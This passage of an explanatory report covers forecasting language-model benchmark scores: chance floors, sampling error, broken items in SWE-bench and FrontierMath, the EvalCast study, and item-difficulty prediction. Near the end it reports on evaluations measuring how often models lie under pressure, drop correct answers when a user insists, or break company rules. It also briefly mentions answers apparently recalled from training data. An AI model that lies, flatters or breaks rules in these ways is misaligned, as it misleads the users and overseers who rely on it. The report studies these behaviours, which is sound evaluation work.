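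Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had already found a similar pattern in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023). It predicted the combined scores of models trained with up to ten times more computing power and missed by about 6 points on average. Its worst errors on individual tasks were often on multiple-choice ones. So although the multiple-choice format makes the score from guessing easiest to calculate, it also makes improvement above that score harder to predict.

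### The number of questions

A forecaster can also calculate how much luck in the draw of questions will move the score. If the model has probability *p* of getting a randomly drawn question right, its mark is 1 or 0, with a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *N* independent marks divides the variance by *N*, so the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

For 500 questions and a true rate of 70%, this gives the earlier figure of about 2 points, and 95% of draws fall within 4 points of 70%. Even a forecaster who knew the true rate would have a mean absolute error of about 1.6 points. The team would need 2,000 questions to halve the margin.

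Scores on smaller tests are much less certain. The hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems, has 43 problems. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on that tier. By this formula, the margin of error is nearly 10 points either way, and each problem is worth more than 2 points.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but vets who write from case notes may well produce several questions about the same cow. If they write five on each of 100 cases, and the model gets either all five right or all five wrong on each case, the test contains only 100 independent pieces of evidence, and the margin grows from 4 points to 9. Answers to real questions about one case won't be that strongly correlated, so the true margin will be between 4 and 9 points.

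Some of the luck comes from guessing and would remain even if the team used the same 500 questions again. *Effect of Chance Success Due To Guessing on Error of Measurement* points out that the number of lucky guesses should follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated coin tosses. If the model answers 300 questions correctly without guessing and guesses at the other 200, each with four options, it will get about 50 of those right, with a standard deviation of about 6. Guessing alone therefore gives the score a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, or 0.8 with ten options.

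### Faulty questions

If a share *f* of the items reject correct answers, a perfect solver scores 1 − *f*. That is the score ceiling.

The best-known case is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-repair problems. A model gets a description of a bug and has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because its model o3 failed to solve them consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. In one, the hidden tests required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned, which caused many valid repairs to fail.

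The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, so it represents 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500. If all 82 were impossible and the other 418 were sound, the ceiling would be about 84%. Applying 59.4% to the whole set would give a ceiling of 41%, which can't be right because the best models had already reached 80.9%. By then, progress had slowed to 6 points in six months, as expected near a ceiling of 84%.

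More attempts don't help when a problem's tests reject every reasonable repair, because the chance of success per run is close to zero. By comparison, a model with a 5% chance per run would solve a problem at least once in 64 independent runs about 96% of the time.

Still, a model can score above this ceiling. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning included details from the software's later release notes, which it had apparently seen in training. If those 31 are among the 82, a model with that kind of knowledge could reach about 90%.

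In a later audit, scores exceeded the calculated ceiling by even more. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, are broken. That would put the ceiling at about 70%, but the best models had already scored 80.3%. Some of the gap comes from tasks whose tests check too little and let incomplete repairs pass. On the lower of OpenAI's two counts, 27.4% of tasks are broken, including 4.1% with such tests. Counting that 4.1% as passable raises the ceiling only to about 77%, still below the actual score. Models must therefore pass a fair number of tasks that reviewers classed as broken, so forecasters should treat 1 − *f* as a rough guide.

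Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a correction, released on 12 June 2026, that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. If every error had turned a right answer into a wrong one, a perfect solver would have scored 58% on the old version. Epoch AI doesn't give a maximum possible score for that version, but it reports that scores rose across the board after the correction while the ranking of models stayed similar, as one would expect if the errors had lowered every model's score.

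No one could have inferred these numbers from either benchmark's format. OpenAI found where to look by studying a model's failures, and Epoch AI's estimate changed as it worked. A month before the correction, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The veterinary team could only guess at *f*. It could base its guess on the fault rates of similar tests, and should probably assume a higher rate for tasks with hidden tests than for simple recall questions.

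### MMLU and MMLU-Pro

MMLU-Pro can be used to test the chance-floor formula because it raised the number of options from MMLU's four to as many as ten. Wang and colleagues published scores on both benchmarks for five models, all of which reasoned step by step before answering. The forecast below applies the correction for guessing to each model's MMLU score to find *g*, then uses *g* to calculate the score with ten options.

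| Model | MMLU | Forecast with ten options | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 86.4% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86.5% | 83.8% | 63.7% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.4% | 75.3% | 55.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 62.7% | 55.2% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 62.4% | 54.9% | 33.7% |

The forecasts are between 14 and 21 points too high. The extra options account for 2 of the 16 points that GPT-4o lost and for less than 8 of the 29 that Gemma-7B lost. Even these shares are slightly too high, because some questions kept fewer than ten options and the average was 9.47.

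The formula assumes that *g* stays the same, but Wang and colleagues set out to change it. They ran eight small models on MMLU and removed every question that more than four of them answered correctly, which eliminated 5,886 of 13,937. Then they added harder science and mathematics problems from other sources. Removing the easier questions could by itself explain much of the drop. If GPT-4o had answered all the removed questions correctly, its score on the rest would have been about 80%, and increasing the number of options to ten would have lowered that to about 76%. The remaining 4 points could easily come from the new problems, or from wrong options that attracted the model more often than blind guessing would. The published scores don't show how much each cause contributed, because nobody ran the models on the old questions with only the number of options changed.

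The harness also made a large difference. When GPT-4o had to answer without reasoning first, its MMLU score barely changed, at 87.2%, so the forecast for ten options barely changed either. But its MMLU-Pro score fell 19 points, to 53.5%.

Extra options can also create faulty questions. A language model wrote the additional wrong answers, and some of them were right. Among the questions taken from MMLU, reviewers found and removed 1,953 correct options marked as wrong. Without that review, the extra options would have lowered the highest achievable score as well as the score expected from guessing.

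The comparison shows that the number of options matters little compared with the difficulty of the questions. It isn't a fair test of the formula, which was never meant to predict what happens when the questions change. On the veterinary team's four-option test, a score of 50% means that *g* is about 0.33, and a score of 80% means about 0.73. The format sets bounds on the score, but the team has to estimate *g* from something other than the format.

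## The view that a written description supports a useful forecast

The veterinary team still has to estimate *g*, the share of questions the model can answer without help from the options. The subject of the test helps with this estimate, though the number of options doesn't. Someone who reads that vets will adapt the questions from case notes on farm animals can compare the test with medical exams already used to test models, and can guess that it will be harder than a quiz on dog breeds.

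Park and colleagues call this kind of forecast anticipatory evaluation. They argue that a language model can often predict from written descriptions which of two similar tests will be harder, though it can't yet predict the scores accurately. Such comparisons could be enough to help researchers decide what to build first. The paper's evidence comes from EvalCast, a collection of descriptions and scores that was named PRECOG in earlier versions.

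### Building EvalCast

EvalCast pairs 2,290 descriptions with published scores, which Park and colleagues took from 1,519 arXiv papers. All the scores are for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Because the model is nearly constant, most of the differences between scores come from the tasks and how researchers set them up, which the descriptions cover.

GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, wrote the descriptions. It read the first 12 pages of the paper that reported a score and identified the paper that had introduced the dataset. Software then fetched that paper and checked that the dataset's name appeared in it. GPT-5-mini used both papers to fill in a fixed form covering the task, the origin of the data, the scoring, the prompts, any other settings and whatever made the task difficult. Park and colleagues left out tasks that involve more than text, scores that don't fit a scale from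 0 to 100, and overall scores on broad benchmarks such as MMLU.

In one entry, GPT-4 sorts help requests from students on programming courses into six categories. The description tells a forecaster that two people labelled the requests, that some requests include code or error messages, and that the model must answer with only the name of a category. GPT-4 scored 85 on one of the categories. In another entry, GPT-4 translates how-to guides into a formal language for planning software, and its accuracy was 15.9%. Most people could probably guess from the descriptions which task is harder, which is the basic reason to expect descriptions to help.

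But the forms contain far more than the veterinary team's short plan, and some of the extra detail comes from hindsight. The form for the programming requests mentions "nuanced distinctions based on subtle cues", which a designer might not notice until people had tried to label the data. Park and colleagues also gave GPT-5-mini the relevant score while it wrote, because a single paper can report many scores and they wanted to make sure it described the right experiment. The human check for leftover scores could hardly have caught a description that made a task sound slightly harder because GPT-5-mini had been given the score of 15.9.

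### How close the forecasts came

On the 1,523 results from 2025, GPT-5's mean absolute error was 14.8 points, about 36% lower than the 23.0 points from always predicting the average score. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model from Alibaba that anyone can download, had an error of about 19.7 points, only 14% lower than that baseline.

Newer software for comparing texts barely improved forecasts based on similar descriptions, the best of which still missed by 20.8 points. GPT-5 must have used something besides how similar the descriptions were, and the obvious candidate is its general knowledge of what GPT-4 and GPT-4o can do.

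A forecast with a mean absolute error of 14.8 points would be some help to the veterinary team, which wants to know whether to expect 50% or 80%. If forecast errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, their standard deviation is about 18.5 points. With a true score of 50%, the forecast would land above 65%, the halfway point, about one time in five, and the team would draw the wrong conclusion. If the choice were between 60% and 70%, the forecast would be only slightly better than chance, misleading the team about two times in five.

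The subject of the test made surprisingly little difference to the error.

| Kind of benchmark | Results | GPT-5's error | Qwen3-32B's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | 60 | 12.0 | 17.9 |
| Knowledge | 970 | 14.5 | 19.3 |
| Reasoning | 1,100 | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| Mathematics | 131 | 15.0 | 21.4 |
| Coding | 170 | 15.1 | 20.4 |
| Following instructions | 382 | 15.5 | 20.7 |
| Safety | 63 | 15.8 | 19.6 |

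The counts add up to more than 1,523 because some results belong to several categories. Both forecasters had the lowest error on multilingual benchmarks. This may be because the scores there lie closer together, but GPT-5's forecasts also correlated most strongly with the results in this category (0.78), so it was probably a little better at forecasting them. This evidence is weak because there are only 60 such results.

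Some of GPT-5's advantage over the average may come from knowing how different metrics behave. One EvalCast entry, about rewriting medical abstracts in plain language, has a ROUGE score of 33.9. ROUGE measures how much the wording overlaps with an expert's version, and even a good rewrite can share few words with that version. A forecaster who knows this will guess low on any ROUGE task, even without knowing any medicine.

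A small study with people used only accuracy scores, so knowing which metrics tend to run low could not improve the forecasts. Seven PhD students in language processing and machine learning each made 20 forecasts from the same descriptions that the models received. They had two to three minutes per forecast and couldn't look anything up. Their mean absolute error was 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for always predicting the average score. GPT-5 had a lower error than the students on the same 140 forecasts, so its forecasts must have drawn on more than differences between metrics.

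The students removed only about a tenth of the baseline's error, which is poor support for the idea that an expert can judge a test from its description. But this was not a very fair trial of experts, because specialists weren't asked to forecast tests in their own field, such as vets for a veterinary exam. Test designers usually know the subject, and they think about their own test for weeks. Park and colleagues call the results exploratory and don't claim that language models forecast better than experts in general.

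### Putting two tests in order

The same errors matter less if the team only wants to know which of two tests is harder. Suppose the actual scores differ by *d* points, and the forecaster's two errors are independent and follow bell curves with standard deviation σ. The difference between the forecasts then has a standard deviation of σ√2, so the chance of getting the order right is

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

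where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. With σ at 18.5, the forecaster is right 65% of the time when the scores differ by 10 points, 78% when they differ by 20 and 87% when they differ by 30.

This is only an illustration, and it is probably too pessimistic for similar tests. If GPT-5 overestimates the score on one test of animal diagnosis, it will probably overestimate the score on another by a similar amount and still rank the two correctly, as Ana's forecasts did. Park and colleagues see the most promise in comparisons like this, between variants of one design in matched settings. In their plot of pairwise accuracy against the minimum gap between scores, GPT-5 is nearly 20 percentage points ahead of Qwen3-32B. The choice of forecaster therefore matters considerably even for comparisons, the easier of the two jobs.

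They illustrate the use of such a comparison with word puzzles from a long-running American radio show. Callers solve the on-air puzzles within seconds, while listeners have a week to think about the off-air ones. Before building a test from either set, a designer could describe both tests and ask for forecasts.

| Puzzles | Forecast for GPT-4o | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| On-air | 68% | 65% |
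| Off-air | 14% | 6% |

The forecasts are good, and the designer would have learned from them that the off-air puzzles leave more room for improvement. But the comparison was very easy, because the actual gap is 59 points and the description of the on-air puzzles includes the remark that they are easier than the weekly ones. A designer who already knew that didn't need GPT-5 to rank them. The useful part of the forecast was its size, though scores of 14% and 6% could still lead to different decisions, because a test on which a model gets almost nothing right may be too hard to show improvement.

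### Searching for evidence

A forecaster can also look up how models did on related tasks. Park and colleagues replaced GPT-5's built-in web search with a tool that searches only arXiv, because the built-in search could lead the model to the papers containing the answers. The tool allows four searches per forecast and returns at most two papers per search.

With the search tool, GPT-5's error fell by only 0.7 points, to 14.0, while Qwen3-32B's rose by 1.2 points. GPT-5 searched about three times per forecast on average, and Qwen3-32B less than once. Most of the papers they found were only moderately relevant. Nearly all of GPT-5's success therefore came from the description and what it already knew.

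If Park and colleagues had kept the built-in search without checking it, they couldn't have told whether the model had become better at forecasting or at finding the answer. The mistake is easy to make because removing names from a description seems like a thorough precaution. Paleka et al. (2026, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*) describe many forms of this temporal leakage and warn that they make results for language-model forecasters hard to trust. A team that lets a forecaster search the web needs both a clean description and a record of what the forecaster retrieved.

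The 79 forecasts for newly released papers from September 2025 are the best evidence that leakage doesn't fully explain GPT-5's accuracy. With search, its error on them was about 45% lower than the baseline's, compared with 36% lower on the main collection, so it did at least as well where it had the least opportunity to see the answers.

### Knowing which forecasts to trust

An average error of 14 points would be less of a problem if the model's confidence indicated which forecasts were more accurate. After each forecast, Park and colleagues asked the model to rate its confidence by choosing one of ten phrases, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Forecasts with higher confidence tended to have smaller errors.

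GPT-5 reported a confidence above 50% for 23 of its 79 forecasts of newly released results, and these missed by 9.3 points on average. The other 56 must have missed by about 16. This would be a real improvement for a team that received one of the confident forecasts, but about seven in ten forecasts had a confidence of 50% or lower. The confident forecasts may also have been for tests with ordinary scores, where predicting the average would have worked well too. Park and colleagues don't give the baseline's error for those 23, so the gain from confidence could be smaller than it looks.

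The pattern was stronger for results from 2023 and 2024 than for those from 2025. Park and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may have seen more examples like the older ones in training. If so, some of its confidence comes from familiarity with the task, and a team with a new kind of test can't count on that familiarity.

The paper's claims on this point have become more cautious. The first version, from September 2025, described the forecasters' uncertainty as well calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches how often forecasts are right. It also called the forecasts for newly released papers a zero-leakage test. In the latest version, Park and colleagues write that their results don't establish calibration and that they can't fully exclude indirect leakage. They now emphasize ordering similar tests more than predicting scores.

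The new wording is easier to defend. The instructions required a level of confidence but didn't define how close a forecast had to be to count as right. If GPT-5 forecasts 65, labels this "likely" and the score is 58, there is no way to tell whether the forecast was right. It would be better to require ranges that should contain the score 80% of the time, and then count how often they do.

### Changing only the number of options

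The option-count experiment shows how GPT-5's forecasts relate to the calculations in the previous section. When Park and colleagues rewrote 50 descriptions to have between 2 and 20 options, the forecasts fell by 15.6 points on average. By the chance-floor formula, going from 2 options to 20 lowers the expected score by

$$(1-g)\left(\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{20}\right) = 0.45\,(1-g)$$

Setting this equal to 0.156 gives a *g* of about 0.65. Park and colleagues don't make this calculation, and it assumes that their 15.6 points is the drop from the fewest options to the most. If so, the average forecast fell by about as much as the score of a model that knows 65% of the answers and guesses the rest. Such a model would score 83% with two options and 67% with twenty.

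That doesn't mean the forecaster was using the formula. Anyone who applied it would lower the forecast each time the number of options increased, so the rank correlation between the number of options and the forecast would be exactly -1 for each description. The median was -0.87, so for at least half of the descriptions, the forecast stayed the same or rose at least once when options were added.

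GPT-5's forecasts departed much further from the formula in a separate example. Park and colleagues described a test in the style of MMLU-Pro and asked GPT-5 to forecast GPT-4o's score with five different numbers of options. The last column of the table uses the formula to calculate the other scores from GPT-5's forecast for ten options, which implies a *g* of 0.67.

| Options | GPT-5's forecast | Formula |
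|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 73% |
| 10 | 70% | 70% |
| 15 | 65% | 69% |
| 20 | 62% | 68% |
| 25 | 60% | 68% |

GPT-5 predicted a drop of 26 points between 5 and 25 options, while the formula gives a drop of about 5 points. Even if a model guessed every answer, its score would fall by only 16 points, from 20% to 4%. GPT-5's prediction might also allow for some of the extra wrong answers misleading a model with partial knowledge of the subject, which is reasonable, but 26 points is a lot to attribute to that effect.

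GPT-5 may instead have relied on a rough memory of GPT-4o's published scores, which were 88.7% on MMLU and 72.6% on MMLU-Pro. Its forecasts were close to these, at 86% for five options and 70% for ten. If so, it attributed the whole difference between the benchmarks to the number of options, although MMLU-Pro also has harder questions. Park and colleagues correctly regard the ten-option forecast as reasonably close to the real score, but the ten-option version is also the one whose score GPT-5 could have read.

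As with the 50 rewritten descriptions, nobody ran a model on the altered tests, so the forecasts for 5, 15, 20 and 25 options can't be checked against actual scores. GPT-5 forecast a score of 86% with five options. A designer who trusted that forecast would reject five options as too easy, when the true score might have been nearer 73%.

### The largest misses

Park and colleagues read the 100 worst forecasts of accuracy scores and labeled each by the kind of task and by the forecaster's mistake.

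| Kind of task | Share | Forecaster's mistake | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clear score for guessing | 35% | Staying too close to the chance score | 34% |
| Several dependent steps | 27% | Underestimating how errors compound | 32% |
| Items selected to be hard | 13% | Assuming general ability carries over | 22% |
| Other | 25% | Other | 12% |

The largest group of tasks has no obvious chance floor. Suppose a test asks whether an X-ray shows a fracture, and 90% of the X-rays don't. A model that always answers "no" scores 90%, well above the 50% floor suggested by the two answer options. A forecaster that starts from the wrong floor and adjusts too little will be far off, even with a good estimate of the model's ability.

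Forecasters' weakness on compounding errors is more surprising, because the arithmetic is simple. A forecaster might notice that each step of the appointment-book tasks looks easy, forget to multiply, and predict 80% instead of 36%. The team could avoid this by asking for the success rate per step and multiplying the rates itself. Similarly, it could ask for *g* and add the chance floor afterwards. Park and colleagues didn't try this, but it would leave the forecaster with only the part that needs judgement.

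A description of a test's subject may not reveal that the questions were selected to be hard. A forecaster who knew that MMLU-Pro covers university subjects, but not that its designers had removed the easier questions, would probably predict too high a score. The veterinary team should therefore mention in its description any plan to discard easy questions.

The shares are hard to interpret without knowing how common each kind of task is in EvalCast. Tasks with several dependent steps make up 27% of the worst misses, but if they also make up 27% of EvalCast, they are no harder to forecast than other tasks. Park and colleagues classed 1,100 of the 1,523 results from 2025 as reasoning benchmarks, so tasks with several steps may well be common. The labels for mistakes are more useful because they give a forecaster some idea of what to check.

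### Forecasts of other results

Forecasting from a description predates EvalCast. *LOVM* (2023) applied the idea to models that match pictures with words. A method had to rank 35 such models and predict their accuracy from a written description of an application, such as telling kinds of flower apart, without seeing any of the pictures. Because these models represent text and images in the same form, a forecaster could run them on written captions in place of photographs. Similarly, the veterinary team could have a language model write sample questions and run the target model on them, although the forecast would then use more than the description.

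Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, kept the benchmarks fixed and varied the method. Their forecaster read about two research ideas, for example two ways of getting a model to break its own rules, and predicted which would do better. They trained a version of GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up papers, and it was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. OpenAI's o3, without that training, did no better than chance. On ideas in language processing, the trained system got 64.4% right and human experts 48.9%. Apparently, general knowledge of the field was not enough for this task, and the forecaster needed training on past results. EvalCast's 767 older results are a much smaller set to learn from.

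Much less accurate forecasts can still save work. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) tested whether language models could pick the better of two machine-learning solutions without running either. They picked correctly in 61.5% of 18,438 pairs, with help from a verified report on the data, which a team with only a plan wouldn't have. An agent that used these forecasts to decide what to run still reached its final results six times faster than agents that ran everything, and did 6% better. A forecaster with the same accuracy would be much less useful to the veterinary team, because the agent makes many small choices and checks them as it goes, while the team will make one expensive choice and find out months later whether it was right.

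### Limits that Park and colleagues acknowledge

Park and colleagues recommend using their forecasts to set priorities and plan pilot studies. But no team has used them to choose between real designs, so nobody knows whether the forecasts would save money or lead to better benchmarks.

The restriction to GPT-4 and GPT-4o may matter because both models are old, and GPT-5's training data will have included many of the huge number of results published for them. A forecaster asked about a model released last month has far fewer published results to draw on. Park and colleagues say they haven't verified that the method works for other families or sizes of model. GPT-5's error was 13.9 points for GPT-4 and 15.2 for GPT-4o, which shows only that it can forecast results for two closely related models about equally well.

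They also caution that the forecasts may rest on correlations that don't reflect causes. For instance, papers in some fields might mostly report tests on which models do badly, because a surprising failure is easier to publish. A forecaster could learn to predict low scores from the style of the description, and would then be wrong about an ordinary test described in the same style.

Park and colleagues rebuilt their descriptions from finished papers, and this is the limit that affects the veterinary team most directly. A team at the planning stage hasn't settled its prompts or discarded the items that don't work, and some of its decisions will change once the vets start writing. A forecast from the team's own plan will therefore probably have a larger error than GPT-5's 14.8 points. To measure the difference, someone would have to collect descriptions from teams before they build their benchmarks,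 then wait for the scores.

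## The view that a forecast needs the questions or a few results

A forecaster who has only the team's description can't tell how many of the 500 questions will be easy and how many hard, because four-option questions on diagnosis in farm animals can be either. One question might describe a dairy cow that stops eating soon after calving and has breath that smells of acetone. Most veterinary students would recognise ketosis, a common metabolic disease, and current models probably would too. In another question, the blood results might fit two diseases, and only a detail in the cow's history would show which one she has.

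Some researchers think that a forecaster has to read the questions or, better still, see some results. Exam boards' field tests support this view, because trying out new questions on candidates would waste time if reading the questions were enough to predict the results.

### Difficulty as a number

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, puts test takers and questions on the same scale. Its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives each test taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty β. The chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between them:

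$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

Suppose a model has an ability of 1.5. If the ketosis question has a difficulty of 0.5, the difference is 1 and the model has a 73% chance of getting it right. If the question with the ambiguous blood results has a difficulty of 3, the difference is -1.5 and the chance is 18%. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

The one-parameter model has no chance floor, so it suits tasks that nobody can solve by guessing. For a four-option test, a forecaster could use the 18% as *g* in the chance-floor formula, which gives 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.18, or about 39%.

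The expected score on the whole test is the average of these chances over all the questions. A forecaster can estimate θ from the model's results elsewhere, but still needs the 500 values of β. Researchers normally get those from results too, by taking a grid of which test takers got which questions right and finding the abilities and difficulties that fit it best. A question that only the strongest test takers answer correctly gets a high β. Forecasting a score before anyone runs the test therefore requires predicting β some other way.

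### Predicting difficulty from the task

In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) tried to do this for coding tasks, which come with far more material than a quiz question, including a problem statement, the surrounding code, the tests that check the answer and a reference solution. A language model rated each task on 15 criteria, such as how much specialist knowledge it needs and how easy the result is to verify. Ge and colleagues used tasks with known results to fit a formula that turns these ratings into a difficulty, then applied it to tasks they had held back.

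They graded the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Random predictions get 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

| What the forecaster uses | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's average success rate | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Also the problem statement | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
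| Also the code, tests and solution | 0.845 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.799 |
| Difficulties measured from results | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

The last row is an upper limit because its difficulties come from results that include the ones being predicted. Reading everything about a task closed about 56% of the gap between the first and last rows on SWE-bench Verified, and between 28% and 36% on the other three benchmarks.

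The problem statement alone did not help with forecasts on GSO, where an agent has to make software run almost as fast as an expert's version. The reference solution mattered most there, and removing it lowered the AUC from 0.774 to 0.728. An instruction to speed up a program may look much the same whether the fix is short or long. On Terminal-Bench, the material beyond the problem statement added only 0.01. Ge and colleagues point out that their experiment can't show whether this material makes a task hard or only reveals that it is.

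A designer with a draft benchmark has no results for any of its tasks. To imitate this situation, Ge and colleagues fitted their formula on three benchmarks and predicted results on the fourth. The AUC was 0.696 for SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 for GSO, compared with 0.571 and 0.637 for a forecast based only on each model's average success rate. Measured task difficulties would have given about 0.91 on both. Ge and colleagues recommend treating predictions for a new benchmark as a rough first estimate.

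### Why a constant guess can score 0.715

The first row of the table uses no information about the tasks, yet every value in it is well above 0.5. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, explain why. (A rollout is one complete run of an agent on a task.) Take a success by agent *a* on task *t* and a failure by agent *a′* on task *t′*, and write $\hat\beta$ for predicted difficulty. The AUC is the chance that the success had the larger gap between ability and difficulty:

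$$\text{AUC} = P(\theta_a - \hat\beta_t > \theta_{a'} - \hat\beta_{t'})$$

If the forecaster predicts the same difficulty for every task, the two difficulties cancel, leaving

$$\text{AUC} = P(\theta_a > \theta_{a'})$$

The AUC here is the chance that the agent behind a randomly chosen success is stronger than the agent behind a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The successful agent is usually the stronger one because strong agents succeed more often. Suppose a strong agent solves 80% of tasks and a weak one solves 20%. A random success then comes from the strong agent 80% of the time, and a random failure comes from the weak agent 80% of the time. In 64% of comparisons, the strong agent succeeded and the weak agent failed. In another 32%, both attempts come from the same agent, which is a tie. The AUC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, even though the forecaster knows nothing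 about the tasks.

Krsteski and Meyer tried several sets of difficulties on their own data, which covers 497 agents.

| Difficulty given to each task | AUC | Pairs in the right order within a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Measured from results | 0.937 | 100% |
| The average for its benchmark | 0.806 | 0% |
| The same for every task | 0.715 | 0% |
| Measured difficulties, shuffled | 0.610 | 50% |

The two values are zero because equal predictions never rank one member of a pair above the other. Shuffled difficulties give a lower AUC than a constant guess because wrong information about the tasks partly hides the differences between agents.

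The benchmark averages look useless in the last column, but they would be very useful to a team forecasting the score of a whole test. Krsteski and Meyer instead want to help a designer choose among candidate tasks for one benchmark, and AUC can't show whether a forecaster is good at that. AUC can still be informative when readers compare it with the right baseline, as Ge and colleagues do. Their AUC of 0.845 on SWE-bench Verified is 0.127 above the baseline of 0.718, and most of its distance from 0.5 comes from knowing the agents.

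### Ranking 5,230 tasks

Krsteski and Meyer grade their forecasts by rank correlation instead. They collected results on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks in fields including software, mathematics, web browsing, office work and computer security. They estimated each task's difficulty with the one-parameter model, then rescaled the difficulties so that every benchmark had the same average and spread.

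Their predictions draw mainly on how a language model handles the text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read a description of each task, its environment and the permitted actions, and wrote out its reasoning without carrying the task out. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B-Base, then read that reasoning. At each point it assigned probabilities to the possible next words, and Krsteski and Meyer calculated their entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are:

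$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

Entropy is 0 if only one continuation is possible, 0.69 if two are equally likely and 4.6 if a hundred are. The idea is that harder tasks produce reasoning with more points of uncertainty, or with those points in different places.

For comparison, they also predicted difficulty from text length alone and from embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the text's meaning. The full feature set consists of entropy from five small models, measures of how much those models disagree, the embeddings, the structure of the text and some facts about the benchmark.

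| Features | Other tasks from the same benchmark known | Unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the text | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embeddings | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy, one model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| Full set | 0.399 | 0.225 |

Both correlations for the full set are modest, and the drop on an unseen benchmark matters more to someone designing a new test. A separate comparison of statistical methods gave slightly higher values, 0.454 and 0.277. In that comparison, forecasts from the full set ordered 68% of task pairs correctly on familiar benchmarks and 60% on unseen ones, compared with 50% by chance. Results varied so much between unseen benchmarks that the forecasts were probably useless for some of them.

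Learning more from familiar benchmarks didn't solve this. Random forests, a more flexible statistical method, raised the correlation on familiar benchmarks to 0.475, but the correlation on unseen ones was only 0.130. Adding more small models to the entropy measure also helped mainly with familiar benchmarks. Krsteski and Meyer suggest that the predictions may depend on each benchmark's phrasing and formatting, which don't indicate difficulty on other benchmarks.

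Because of the rescaling, even a perfect forecast of this kind wouldn't show whether the average score will be 20% or 80%. The veterinary team couldn't use it to choose between two designs. The forecast could help later, if the vets wrote 800 questions and the team wanted to keep the 500 hardest.

The method uses far fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) than running agents does. Measuring the difficulty of 100 tasks with ten runs each takes about 100 million tokens if a run uses 100,000. Krsteski and Meyer put the total for their features at about 4 million, one twenty-fifth as many. The saving would matter little for a multiple-choice test, where running all the questions takes few tokens anyway.

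### Tasks that are harder or easier than predicted

A task may be hard because it demands great skill or because its tests reject correct answers. Krsteski and Meyer propose finding suspicious tasks by comparing their measured difficulty with their predicted difficulty. A task that is much harder than predicted may be broken, and one that is unexpectedly easy may have been in the models' training data.

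They illustrate this with two tasks from OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, both repairs to Django, a tool for building websites. OpenAI had found that one task's description left out necessary information. Only 9% of attempts at that task succeeded, and its measured difficulty was 1.41 standard deviations above the prediction. OpenAI had discussed the other task as an example of contamination. 72% of attempts at it succeeded, and its measured difficulty was 0.56 standard deviations below the prediction.

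Both differences have the expected sign, but two cases are weak evidence. The predicted difficulty was 0.05 for both tasks, so the success rates alone would have separated them just as well. A difference of -0.56 isn't unusual either. When predictions and measurements correlate at only about 0.4, roughly a quarter of tasks should fall at least that far below the prediction, assuming the errors follow a bell curve. Someone using this method to flag contaminated tasks would have to check many sound ones to find a few that are contaminated.

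The comparison also needs results for the task, so it can help repair a benchmark but can't contribute to the first forecast of its score.

### Asking the model that will take the test

The model under test might seem well placed to judge the questions, since it will have to answer them. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models (counting different reasoning settings separately) to predict their own results on nine evaluations from descriptions of them.

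Most of these evaluations measure behaviour instead of knowledge. In one, a model answers an MMLU question, a user insists that a different option is right, and the researchers count how often the model abandons a correct answer. The model predicts that rate for each MMLU subject. In others, it predicts how often it will lie under pressure or break a company's rules. Only one of the nine measures plain accuracy, again by subject. Blandfort and Pawar calculate the correlation between predicted and actual rates within each evaluation, so a model scores well if it predicts where its rate will be high or low.

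The average correlation was 0.04 when the models were given only a description. It rose to 0.19 when they were given their own results under other conditions, and to 0.24 when they were given the exact questions. Blandfort and Pawar had preregistered the claim that this information would help, and the results supported it. On the evaluations the claim covered, providing the questions raised the correlation by 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.29).

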